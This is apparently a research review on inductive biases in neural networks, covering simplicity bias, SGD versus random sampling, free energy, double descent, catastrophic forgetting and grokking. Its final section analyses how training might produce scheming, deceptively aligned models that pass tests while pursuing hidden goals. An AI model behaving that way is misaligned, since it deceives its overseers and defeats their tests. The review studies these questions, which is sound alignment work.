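$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that a network with random parameters computes the function $f$. $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. If $a$ is 1, every 20 additional bits of complexity lower the upper bound on $P(f)$ by a factor of about a million.

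The bound is only an upper limit, so it implies that complex functions must be rare, but a particular simple function may be rare too. Nobody can compute $K(f)$ exactly, so researchers use substitutes, such as how far a compression program can shrink a list of the function's outputs. Because $a$ and $b$ vary with the network, the bound doesn't help decide between two rules of similar length, such as sorting by colour and sorting by shape.

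If this account is right, most of the inductive bias exists before training begins, and the data only eliminate the functions that don't fit.

### Does SGD find what random sampling would find?

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares the probability that SGD finds a particular function with the probability that a network with random parameters computes that function, given that this network fits the training data.

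In the main experiment, a network learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits using 10,000 MNIST training images. The researchers trained it a million times from different random starting points, stopping each run as soon as the network fitted all the training images, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. Two trained networks counted as the same function if they gave the same 100 answers. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible sets of answers, and only about one in $10^{25}$ contains three errors or fewer.

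Drawing random parameters until a network fit 10,000 images would take impractically long. Mingard and colleagues therefore estimated the random-sampling probabilities using Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact as a network's layers grow infinitely wide.

The two sets of probabilities were close. The same few dozen functions, out of the $10^{30}$, accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and each function's two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the approximation. The functions with high probability also tended to be simple, in the sense that few test images lay close to the boundary between "odd" and "even". Similar results held for clothing photographs, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is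 not the main source of inductive bias, although the choice of optimiser has measurable secondary effects.

For safety research, the most important limitation is that two networks counted as the same function if they agreed on all 100 test images, even if they would have disagreed about other kinds of images. In the coloured-shapes example, a network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape would have counted as the same function if the test set contained only blue discs and red squares. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about ordinary generalisation but little about behaviour outside the range of the training data.

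The account also predicts that networks with a weaker simplicity bias should generalise worse. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a 2025 test of this by Mingard and others, who moved networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which small changes to the input cause large changes in the output. The bias towards simple functions became weaker, and generalisation got worse.

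### Replacing gradient descent with guesswork

A more direct test is to draw random parameters, without gradient descent, until a network fits the training data. Such studies have disagreed. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained by SGD. Yang and others (2026) estimated how much parameter space each level of accuracy occupies, and found that a typical solution was often at least as good as the one SGD reaches.

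The first study had used at most 32 training examples and the second far more, so Pakman and colleagues tested training sets of intermediate size, using small networks whose parameters were all +1 or −1. Random guessing would have taken far too long with 600 examples, so they borrowed a method from statistical physics. It flips a few parameters at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts moves towards rare combinations more readily than moves towards common ones. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimate is reliable. They could then read off the test accuracy of a typical network that fits the training data perfectly.

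These are their results for the basic network on handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10%:

| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent on all the data | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The gap between random sampling and gradient descent fell from 30.2 points to 13.5. It also shrank in most of Pakman and colleagues' other tests, though in one network it then widened again. They conclude that the optimiser contributes most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile the two earlier studies, and it fits the close match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images.

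Comparing errors weakens the conclusion. With 30 images, the random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 images it made 2.2 times as many. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. So the architecture alone accounted for most of the improvement from 10% to a good score, but it is not clear that the optimiser's contribution would disappear with more data. Networks with two-valued parameters are also very different from language models.

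### What gradient descent adds

Matrix factorisation gives the clearest case of a bias that comes from the optimiser. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers by writing the table as a product of two or more matrices and adjusting their entries. Suppose the first row of the table is 1, 2 and the second row is 2 and an unknown number. If the second row is twice the first, the unknown number is 4. The table then has rank one, which means that every row is a multiple of the same row, and this is the lowest rank possible for a table that isn't all zeros. But if the matrices are large enough, their product can match the three known entries with any number in the fourth position.

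Gradient descent ends up near 4 if it starts from very small values. The product is a sum of separate patterns, and each pattern grows at a rate that depends on its current size and on how much it would reduce the loss. The most useful pattern therefore grows faster and faster while the others are still close to zero. By the time the others could matter, the first has fitted the known entries and little loss is left to reduce.

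Random guessing has no such tendency when the matrices are wide. Each entry of the table is then a sum of many independent random terms, and the four entries are almost independent of one another. You learn almost nothing about the fourth from knowing that the other three are 1, 2 and 2. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that random guessing generalises worse in matrix factorisation as width increases. To their knowledge, this is the first proven case in which random guessing does worse than gradient descent.

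They also proved that guesswork improves as the number of matrices increases. This is probably because a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so a deeper architecture already has some of the bias that gradient descent would otherwise have to supply. Even in this simple setting, then, one has to know the network's shape to tell whether the bias comes from the architecture or from gradient descent.

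The low-rank tendency also appears outside matrix factorisation. Andriushchenko and others found in 2023 that SGD with large steps leads networks to represent their inputs using fewer independent features. Developers often change the step size, so they may be changing the inductive bias without intending to. *Evidence Sets* listed the possibility that SGD adds little or no inductive bias of its own. That now looks too strong as a general claim, though it may be nearly right for wide networks with plenty of data.

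### Slow patterns before fast ones

Another well-known bias favours low frequencies, meaning patterns in which the output changes slowly as the input changes. If the true function is a gentle wave with a fine ripple on top, a standard network will usually learn the wave long before the ripple.

The theory of very wide networks offers an explanation. It treats the function to be learned as a sum of patterns, and the error in pattern $k$ after training for a time $t$ shrinks in proportion to

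$$e^{-r_k t}$$

where the rate $r_k$ depends on the architecture and the data. In standard networks, slower patterns usually have higher rates. Suppose the wave has a rate of 1 and the ripple a rate of 0.01. At $t = 5$, less than 1% of the error in the wave remains, but 95% of the error in the ripple does. A developer who stopped training there would have a network that had learned almost nothing but the wave.

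That explanation concerns what happens during training, but part of the bias exists before training begins. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks with random parameters tend to compute functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. They attribute this largely to the activation function, the fixed function each unit applies to its input.

If they are right, changing the curve should change what a network learns easily. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 6,000 small language models. The researchers let training adjust the curves on one kind of text, froze them, and used them in new models trained from scratch, typically transferring only 128 numbers. The curves improved results on all seven collections of text when the new models trained on the same kind of material.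 But curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language and computer code. The benefit disappeared when the researchers tuned the curves on text with its words in scrambled order, which suggests that the curves had captured something about structure and not just how often each word occurs.

The researchers used models with only 40 to 120 million parameters and mostly measured how well they predicted text. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to predict behaviour from simplicity alone. A function that is easy for one network to learn may be hard for another with slightly different curves, so we can't use "training prefers simple functions" to make predictions about a network until we know what counts as simple for that network.

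### Why more data can favour more complex solutions

Wide basins are often treated as a sign of good generalisation, and the evidence partly supports this. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) repeated the poisoning experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that poisoned solutions usually had much smaller basins, as the volume account predicts. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to make a noticeable difference.

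They then compared solutions learned from different amounts of correctly labelled data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fitted any 600 of them, and it generalised far better than one trained on only those 600. But in the loss landscape for those 600 images, the better network lay in the smaller basin. Training on 600 images never found solutions like it, presumably because the poor solutions occupied much more of the parameter space.

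As Fan and colleagues added data, almost all the basins shrank, but those of the poor solutions shrank faster, so the better solution eventually had the larger basin. On two other tasks, however, sorting points on a spiral and arithmetic with remainders, training sometimes settled in the smaller basin. Their volume estimates are also rough, because they measured outwards from each solution in straight lines, which can miss parts of a basin that lie round a bend. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) develops a more careful method, which estimates how likely the random starting distribution is to produce a network like the trained one.

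A solution with a large basin is easy to find given the data so far, but it may not be correct.

### Free energy

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, gives this trade-off between fit and volume an exact form. It is a Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. For a region of parameter space around some solution, the theory defines a quantity called the free energy, which is approximately

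$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the average loss of the solution at the centre of the region, and the logarithm is the natural one. The number $\lambda$, known as the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's effective complexity. The posterior probability of the region is proportional to $e^{-F}$, so a lower free energy means a more probable region.

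The coefficient $\lambda$ describes how quickly the volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one nearby shrinks as $\varepsilon$ falls. This volume is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ divides it by about a million if $\lambda$ is 20 and by about $10^{18}$ if $\lambda$ is 60. With $n$ examples, the posterior gives very little weight to any setting whose average loss is more than about $1/n$ above the best. The remaining volume is therefore about $(1/n)^{\lambda}$, and its negative logarithm is $\lambda \log n$, the second term of the formula.

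In a model where every parameter makes a separate difference, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be much smaller, because many parameters can change, alone or in combination, without affecting the network's output. So a network with billions of parameters can still contain solutions that are simple in this sense.

In an invented example, a simple solution has a loss of 0.100 and $\lambda = 20$. A complex one fits slightly better, with a loss of 0.098, but has $\lambda = 60$.

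| Examples ($n$) | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,184 | 1,533 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 10,230 | 10,491 | Simple |
| 250,000 | 25,249 | 25,246 | About level |
| 1,000,000 | 100,276 | 98,829 | Complex |

The simpler, less accurate solution is more probable under the posterior as long as $0.002n$ is less than $40 \log n$, which holds until $n$ reaches about 250,000. At 10,000 examples, the odds in its favour are about $10^{151}$ to one.

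If the two solutions had exactly the same loss, the simple one would stay ahead, and its advantage would grow with the data. In singular learning theory, the network usually outputs probabilities, and more data penalise ever smaller departures from the best probabilities. Both regions therefore lose volume, but the complex one loses it faster. In the coloured-shapes classifier, by contrast, ten thousand more blue discs left the odds between colour and shape unchanged, because every parameter setting that gave the correct labels remained correct.

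Everything above concerns Bayesian sampling, which is different from SGD. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes a partial connection between the two. SGD's path is noisy because it uses a random batch of examples at each step. If the noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, then at the right noise level SGD would visit each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. Real SGD noise is not that uniform, so the theory's predictions about actual training need experimental testing.

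### A worry about alignment

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on alignment, uses the free energy to argue that a perfect specification would not be enough. Suppose a developer wrote thousands of pages of rules for a model's behaviour, along with training data on which the intended behaviour had the lowest possible loss. Following all the rules might require the model to represent many exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A cruder strategy that complied on most of the training examples would have a slightly higher loss but a lower $\lambda$. With limited data, the cruder strategy could be more probable, just as the simple solution is in the table.

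This goes further than the usual inner alignment concern, in which two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training. Here, training may still produce the shortcut even though the data distinguish it from the intended solution.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and others as evidence that such trade-offs occur in practice. Carroll and others trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. SGD first approached a solution that worked for new rules, and later moved to one that had memorised the rules in the training set. The estimated $\lambda$ was lower for the first solution, so training went from simple to complex, much as the posterior does when $n$ increases.

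The experiment supports the predicted order, but its simple solution was the one that generalised, so it does not suggest that simple solutions are usually the dangerous ones. The alignment worry also assumes that intended behaviour is more complex than the alternatives, as measured by $\lambda$ in a real network. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for this from the complexity of human values. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on how many words it takes to describe human values rather than on a measurement of $\lambda$.

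The worry is more serious for fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations than for pretraining, where the amount of data should outweigh most differences in complexity. But a pretrained model may need only a small adjustment to produce some complicated behaviours, so values of $\lambda$ based on a random start could be badly misleading.

Based on the formula, developers could remedy some shortcuts by adding training cases on which the simpler and better solutions behave differently. If the developer in the example did this and the difference in loss widened from 0.002 to 0.02, the better solution would overtake the simpler one at about 20,000 examples instead of 250,000. But this, like moving the arrow around in the maze, would help little against scheming.

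## Do inductive biases stay the same as models grow?

In the free-energy example, adding data alone reversed the preference for the simple solution. So even a correct theory of inductive bias can predict that a preference will reverse as a system grows. Developers usually scale up parameters, data and training time together, and these can push the same bias in opposite directions.

### Double descent

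As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, rises, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Classical statistics explains the first fall and the rise. Very small models miss real patterns, so error falls as they grow, but it rises once they are flexible enough to fit noise in their training data. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model can only just fit its training data exactly.

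Mikhail Belkin and colleagues proposed in 2018 that this pattern was general, and showed it in decision trees and small neural networks. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for it in modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). In one experiment, they trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes over the training data, with 15% of the training images mislabeled. As they widened the network's layers, its test error fell, rose to a peak around the smallest width that could fit all the training labels, and fell again.

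The same curve appeared when a wide network of fixed size was trained for longer. More data could also hurt performance. Some transformers trained to translate German into English did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000.

Nakkiran and colleagues connect these results through what they call effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Wider layers and longer training both raise it. Test error peaks when it is close to the number of training examples. A network that easily fits 4,000 examples may only just fit 18,000, so the extra data can push it back to the peak.

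An invented example with two or three parameters shows why learners do badly at the threshold. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$, and a learner has two examples with slightly wrong labels. The inputs (1, 1) have the label 2.1 instead of 2.0, and the inputs (1, 1.1) have 2.0 instead of 2.1. A learner with one weight for each input can fit both labels exactly in only one way. Now add an irrelevant third input that is 1 in the first example and −1 in the second. Infinitely many solutions now fit, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

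| | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Weight on $x_3$ | Prediction for (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two weights | 3.1 | −1 | none | 4.1 |
| Three weights | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The third input contains no information about $y$. It helps because it allows more than one solution, and gradient descent's bias towards small weights then leads to a good one. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in deep networks, but they describe the mechanism there as an open question.

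### Are larger models simpler?

Two weeks after the paper appeared, Hubinger (evhub, 2019) drew a conclusion for AI safety in *Inductive biases stick around*. He had heard people argue that inductive biases would soon stop mattering as models and datasets grew, just as the prior in Bayesian statistics loses influence as data accumulate.

Hubinger answered that every network past the interpolation threshold already fits its training data perfectly, so if a larger one generalises better, the improvement must come from inductive bias. If that bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, he argued, then larger networks with zero training error are simpler than smaller networks with zero training error. Their parameters contain a lot of noise, so he did not think a shorter program could reproduce them. He meant that their "essential complexity", which leaves out that noise, is lower, but he offered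 no measure of it.

He cared about this because of an argument that training might produce a model that searches internally through possible plans. Such a search is a compact way to generate many different behaviours, so a bias towards simplicity would favour it. The argument would be much weaker if simplicity stopped mattering in large models.

The commenter samsamoa objected that double descent appears only when people train models far longer than necessary. If they use early stopping, halting training once error on held-out data stops improving, performance improves steadily with model size. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the peak in error, but thought it more interesting that bigger models have better inductive biases as well as more room to fit the data. Samsamoa accepted both advantages but saw no sharp change from one to the other.

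The experiments mostly support samsamoa. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Deep double descent*, says the effect appears when models are trained without early stopping or regularisation. That is slightly oversimplified, since Nakkiran and colleagues also saw it in a network trained with weight decay, and in one case the peak remained even with the best possible early stopping. The effect also depends on label noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found no second descent over training time in ResNet-18, at any width, when fewer than 2.5% of the labels were wrong.

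Early stopping also makes it harder to infer inductive bias from performance. If training stops before the training error reaches zero, a larger network may do better because it fits the training data better, so researchers can't attribute the whole improvement to inductive bias. But developers don't always stop early. When OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on example answers in 2022, it made 16 passes over them, even though the loss on held-out examples began to rise after one. People preferred the answers of the models that had trained for longer.

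Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the post for his newsletter, reasoned in the opposite direction. He assumed that larger models are more complex and concluded that something odd must be happening in double descent. He accepted that double descent occurs in some situations, but not that it occurs in most realistic ones. He also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit all their data, which would put them below the threshold. He added that this is also true of people, who do search through plans, so the worry about internal search should not depend on double descent.

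Hubinger narrowed the claim in his replies. He told another commenter, Matthew Barnett, that double descent definitely implies greater simplicity only for a fixed dataset. For example, a person's concept of a dog is probably still more complicated than an image classifier's, because the person has learned from much more data. He did think larger models had some general tendency to find simpler solutions. Shah pointed out that in Bayesian learning the prior influences the result from the start, not just once the model fits the data perfectly. Hubinger answered that current training may give too much weight to fitting the data and too little to its implicit prior.

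The word "simple" is also a problem because it can mean either smooth or short to describe, as John Maxwell, another commenter, noted. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth. The case for internal search relies on the short-description sense, so if SGD prefers smooth functions, it may have no tendency to find a search procedure.

Shah comments that inductive bias matters more when the model grows and the dataset stays the same, because more solutions then fit the data, and matters less when only the dataset grows. Hubinger was therefore right that biases need not fade as models grow, but his argument gives little reason to think that the solutions these biases favour are simple in the sense it requires.

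### Models that see their data once

Developers have increased both, so it matters which grew faster. Two years later, Branwen raised this in the comments on *Evidence Sets*. He wrote that nobody training a large language model had ever used all the text in the available datasets or made more than one full pass over it. He expected developers to keep training on fresh data and discarding it, because a model learns more from a new example than from an old one.

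The author had assumed that a network more or less had to fit its training data exactly to perform well. He called Branwen's point "a tremendously important crux". If Branwen was right, many of the intuitions he had seen on the Alignment Forum "could be potentially thrown in the bin", since they came from research on overparameterised networks.

Pretraining has come to fit Branwen's view better. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. No network of that size could memorise so much text, so results about networks that fit their data perfectly do not directly apply.

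Researchers don't use the word "overparameterised" consistently. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call their small language models heavily overparameterised and, in the same sentence, never at risk of overfitting. In the usual sense, an overparameterised network is at risk of overfitting if its training data contain errors. Readers therefore have to check how close the training loss is to zero rather than rely on the term.

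Fine-tuning is closer to the older experiments. A large model can easily memorise a few thousand conversations, especially over 16 passes, and a larger model has more ways to fit them. So the research on overparameterised networks probably applies better to fine-tuning, when developers shape a model's conduct, than to pretraining, when the model learns most of what it knows.

### Do larger models forget less?

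In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an earlier skill when it learns a new one. Once training moves to a second dataset, the loss function no longer rewards good performance on the first. *Evidence Sets* predicted with high confidence that forgetting would persist as models grow.

Branwen asked how the author could be so confident, given a recent anonymous paper, *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. The author had not known about the paper, but after a quick look he objected that the experimenters told their networks which task each test example came from. Anyone with that information could avoid forgetting by saving a copy of the network after every task. He thought a realistic test would add thousands of new image categories over hundreds of steps, with limited time to retrain.

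Branwen replied that large models learn representations that many tasks share, so less has to change for each new task. They often need no retraining, because a user can describe the new task in a prompt. The author was not persuaded and left the entry on his list.

According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ramasesh and others (2022) found that pretrained networks forget less as they get larger, perhaps because their internal representations overlap less. But *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reviews evidence that size helps only if the network is pretrained, and that training for longer removes the benefit.

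Robot-control models may be an exception. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compared four such models trained from scratch. The smallest, with fewer than 20 million parameters, had a forgetting score of 0.11. The largest, with about 330 million, scored slightly below zero, which means learning new tasks made it a little better at the old ones. The comparison is small, and the researchers call it an initial investigation.

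Results conflict on whether larger language models forget more. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites tests on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, in which the larger ones forgot more. In *RL's Razor* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but all three sizes lost much of their earlier performance in reaching high accuracy on the new task. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models from several families by size and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting, except in a few behaviours such as citing sources, where the smaller models got worse.

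The author was therefore too confident, but there is little evidence so far from fine-tuned language models to support Branwen's optimism. Forgetting weakens with size in some pretrained networks and persists in others. We can't predict from a model's size alone whether it will keep a tendency from an earlier stage of training.

Earlier training can also hinder later learning. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image classifiers on images with random labels and then, for much longer, mostly on a real task. They compared these networks with others that had learned the real task from the start. Narrow networks that began with random labels ended with clearly higher error, but this gap almost disappeared in wide networks. The narrow networks had enough parameters for the real task, but they relied more on units that the random labels had already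 made active.

By the end, networks of every size had mostly stopped giving the random labels. Testing a narrow network for its early behaviour would have shown little trace of it, even though that behaviour was still making the network worse at something else.

Harwani and Zheng also found this effect in language models with 100 million, 500 million and a billion parameters, though their earlier results alone would suggest that it fades with scale. They increased the data along with the model size. Each model trained on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then mostly on English for the second half. At every size, the models that didn't start with English finished with a clearly higher loss on English than those that did.

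One weakness of this comparison is that the models that began with English saw roughly twice as much of it. Harwani and Zheng answer that each half was long enough for training to level off. If so, the effect depends on a model's size relative to its data, and a billion-parameter model trained on a proportionally large dataset is no less susceptible to it than a small model. When Harwani and Zheng replaced 30% of the updates throughout training with batches from a sample of the English text, the billion-parameter models recovered part of the loss.

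### Can a model change suddenly?

Branwen, who wrote *Evidence Sets*, did withdraw the entry on gradual change. He pointed to adversarial images, to actions that a model rates almost equally, and to prompts, where a few words can transform a large model's behaviour without changing any of its parameters. Some training methods even aim to produce a network that can adapt to a new task with a single update. He thought that scaling greatly increases the danger of an abrupt change in strategy.

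His examples involve changes of very different sizes. In one, the disastrous action has a value of 0.4999999 and the good one 0.5000001, so changing the ratio by less than one part in a million would reverse the decision. He suggested that the probabilities themselves would be more informative, and imagined an update that raised the chance of the disastrous action from 0.9% to 51%, which would multiply the odds by about 115. He thought such a jump was probably possible, but neither he nor Branwen cited a measurement of how large the jumps in big models are. It is unknown whether such jumps become more common as models grow.

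The author replaced the withdrawn entry with grokking, a late and sudden switch from memorising to generalising. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in *Grokking* (2022), using small networks that learned arithmetic with remainders. If the numbers run from 0 to 96, there are only 9,409 possible sums, and a network quickly memorises the ones in its training set. For a long time afterwards, it does badly on the sums the researchers held back. Then, after many more passes over the same data, its accuracy on those sums rises sharply.

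Shah suggested that gradient descent soon finds a way to memorise the answers, then drifts more or less at random until it happens upon the general rule. Later work suggests that the process is less random. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does modular addition and then tracked that method through training. The method developed gradually while test accuracy barely moved. Accuracy rose suddenly when weight decay pushed the network to discard its memorised answers.

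This partly supports the idea behind the gradual change entry. Hubinger had wanted to inspect a model during training and catch it switching strategy. In Nanda's network, tracking the right internal quantity would have given plenty of warning of the switch, even though the network's answers gave none. However, Nanda and colleagues knew which quantity to track only because they had already taken the finished network apart.

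Grokking may not persist at scale, because it usually takes many passes over a small dataset, which is very unlike pretraining. Large language models do sometimes improve abruptly on particular tasks, but Branwen warned that this might be a different phenomenon from grokking.

### Preferences that reverse

Some biases change direction with more pretraining. The clearest case is RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Alex Warstadt and colleagues (2020) gave it a linguistic version of the coloured-shapes problem. They fine-tuned models to sort sentences into two classes, using examples in which a surface feature and a grammatical feature both predicted the correct class. For instance, every sentence in one class might contain "the" and have a main verb ending in "-ing". They then tested the models on sentences where the two features pointed to different classes.

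Warstadt and colleagues pretrained some of the models themselves, on between a million and a billion words. These models learned to represent grammatical features fairly early but still tended to classify sentences by surface features. The published RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, relied on the grammatical feature much more often, though not on every task. The fine-tuning examples did not favour either feature, so the change came from pretraining.

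A researcher who had studied only models trained on the smaller datasets could have correctly reported that they prefer surface features, but would have been wrong about the next model. *Evidence Sets* makes roughly the same claim, that pretrained models prefer surface features. In a footnote, the author acknowledged the RoBERTa result as evidence against this claim, but suspected that the tests had the same flaws as others he had criticised. The RoBERTa result also fits Branwen's explanation of scale, in which general rules overtake shortcuts once the data are rich enough.

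Size can also change how much a model relies on what it learned in training when the prompt contradicts it. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts containing examples with reversed labels, such as enthusiastic film reviews marked "negative". Small models largely went on labelling new reviews in the usual way, while large models followed the examples and reversed the labels.

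So the models' tendency to favour what they learned in pretraining over the prompt weakened as they grew. But instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses, made the models rely more on the usual meanings of the labels. Fine-tuning a scaled-up model could therefore undo some of the change that scale had brought.

### Adversarial features

Making a network larger does little to protect it from adversarial examples unless developers also change the training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered photographs imperceptibly to make a network misclassify them, for example by mistaking a dog for a cat. They labelled each altered picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network only on these pictures. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did well on ordinary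 photographs with their true labels.

The invisible alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to tell cats from dogs. Standard training picks up these patterns because they are useful, and the loss doesn't require features to be visible to people. Using the patterns also lowers the loss for a larger network, which is a good reason to expect this bias to persist.

Developers can make a network more robust to attack through adversarial training, which means showing it altered images with the correct labels during training. Size then matters much more. Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, found that making a ResNet deeper than 101 layers hardly improved its ordinary accuracy, but its robustness to attack kept improving up to 638 layers. Branwen mentioned a theoretical result that, as he remembered it, implied that even the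 largest image classifiers of 2021 were about a hundred times too small to begin to be robust.

Another commenter on *Evidence Sets* bet that the section on adversarial examples would not hold up. He blamed the vulnerability on graphics chips, which had given developers little reason to build sparse networks, in which most parameters or units are zero. He argued that sparse networks would filter out the noise that attackers exploit. The author replied that filtering out average noise is much easier than resisting noise an attacker has chosen, and that the papers supporting the commenter's claim had used weak attacks. If the commenter were right, vulnerability could persist however much networks were scaled up, then disappear when the hardware changed.

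### Does architecture matter less at scale?

If the differences between architectures disappeared with size, findings about one large network would apply to others. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), by Yi Tay and colleagues, compared ten architectures over a range of sizes and found that they improve at different rates, so the best one at a small size may not be the best at a larger size. Teney and colleagues, however, cite this paper among other earlier work for the view that the choice of architecture can become less important with scale.

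Teney and colleagues asked how far the standard transformer is from the best design for a given task. They tuned the activation curves for each task, as they later did for different kinds of text. Networks with tuned curves did much better on simple algorithmic tasks. They learned four-digit addition two to three times as fast as standard ones, and on some tasks the large differences between training runs almost vanished. But a curve tuned for one algorithmic task often did worse than the standard curve on another.

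The random starting point had a large influence on how well a network learned a task when the standard architecture suited the task badly, but nearly every run reached the same result when the architecture suited it well. The predictability of training may therefore depend on the match between architecture and task, and a developer could find one behaviour reliable and another dependent on the random starting point in the same model.

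On children's stories the gains were small, mostly around half a percentage point of next-token prediction accuracy, but they did not shrink as the networks widened. With four layers, the gain was 0.5 points at the narrowest width and 2.4 points at the widest, which was eight times as wide. The gain did shrink during training, and the researchers acknowledge that such effects may vanish with more data. Here again, adding parameters and adding data seem to have opposite effects.

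The same group's later study of domain-specific biases supports the same conclusion, within a narrow range. On mathematics questions, Teney and colleagues found that tuned curves raised a 4-layer model's accuracy from 86.2% to 87.0% and a 12-layer model's from 88.4% to 89.7%. The advantage lasted up to about 20 training tokens per parameter. They leave open whether scaling would eventually remove it.

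## Can inductive biases tell us whether training will produce a scheming model?

In most of the examples so far, a researcher could find out what a network had learned by testing it on something new, such as a red disc. A capable schemer would pass any such test it recognised as one, so a developer can't tell from behaviour alone whether training has produced a schemer or an aligned model. If reasoning about inductive biases can support conclusions about safety at all, it ought to help here.

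In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger introduces the problem with another of Cotra's illustrations. A child inherits a large business and has to hire someone to run it. The candidates include saints, who want to help the child; sycophants, who want to please the child and follow the letter of any instructions; and schemers, who want the business for their own purposes and behave impeccably until they control it. A saint and a schemer would do equally well in an interview. Hubinger argues that machine learning would, by default, produce a schemer.

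### Three models that would pass every test

Hubinger assumes that developers will eventually train models in such varied environments that a model can do well only by fully understanding what the developers want. He contrasts this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead. Developers can remove that shortcut by moving the coin. Hubinger imagines them removing every such shortcut, which he calls the limit of adversarial training.

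Three kinds of model would still get perfect scores. An *internally aligned* model has the developers' goal as its own. A *corrigibly aligned* model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A *deceptively aligned* model, or schemer, has some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well so that training won't change that goal. Hubinger borrows a comparison from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he is devoted to working out what it says. Blaise Pascal would rather be doing something else, but he follows it strictly because he fears hell.

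### If the course of training matters

Hubinger did not know how inductive biases work in general, so he ran the analysis twice, under different assumptions about path dependence. If path dependence is high, two runs of the same training procedure can produce models that fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data, because of what each model happened to learn along the way.

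Hubinger's best evidence for high path dependence is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Researchers fine-tuned many copies of the language model BERT on the same data. On further tasks, some copies performed almost identically and others completely differently. Hubinger also mentions reinforcement learning, where one run may succeed and an identical one may learn almost nothing, and a paper arguing that researchers can get a statistically significant result by repeating a training run and reporting the best attempt. Both are weaker evidence for his purpose. A run that learns nothing hasn't fitted the training data, so it doesn't show that models with equally good training scores generalise differently.

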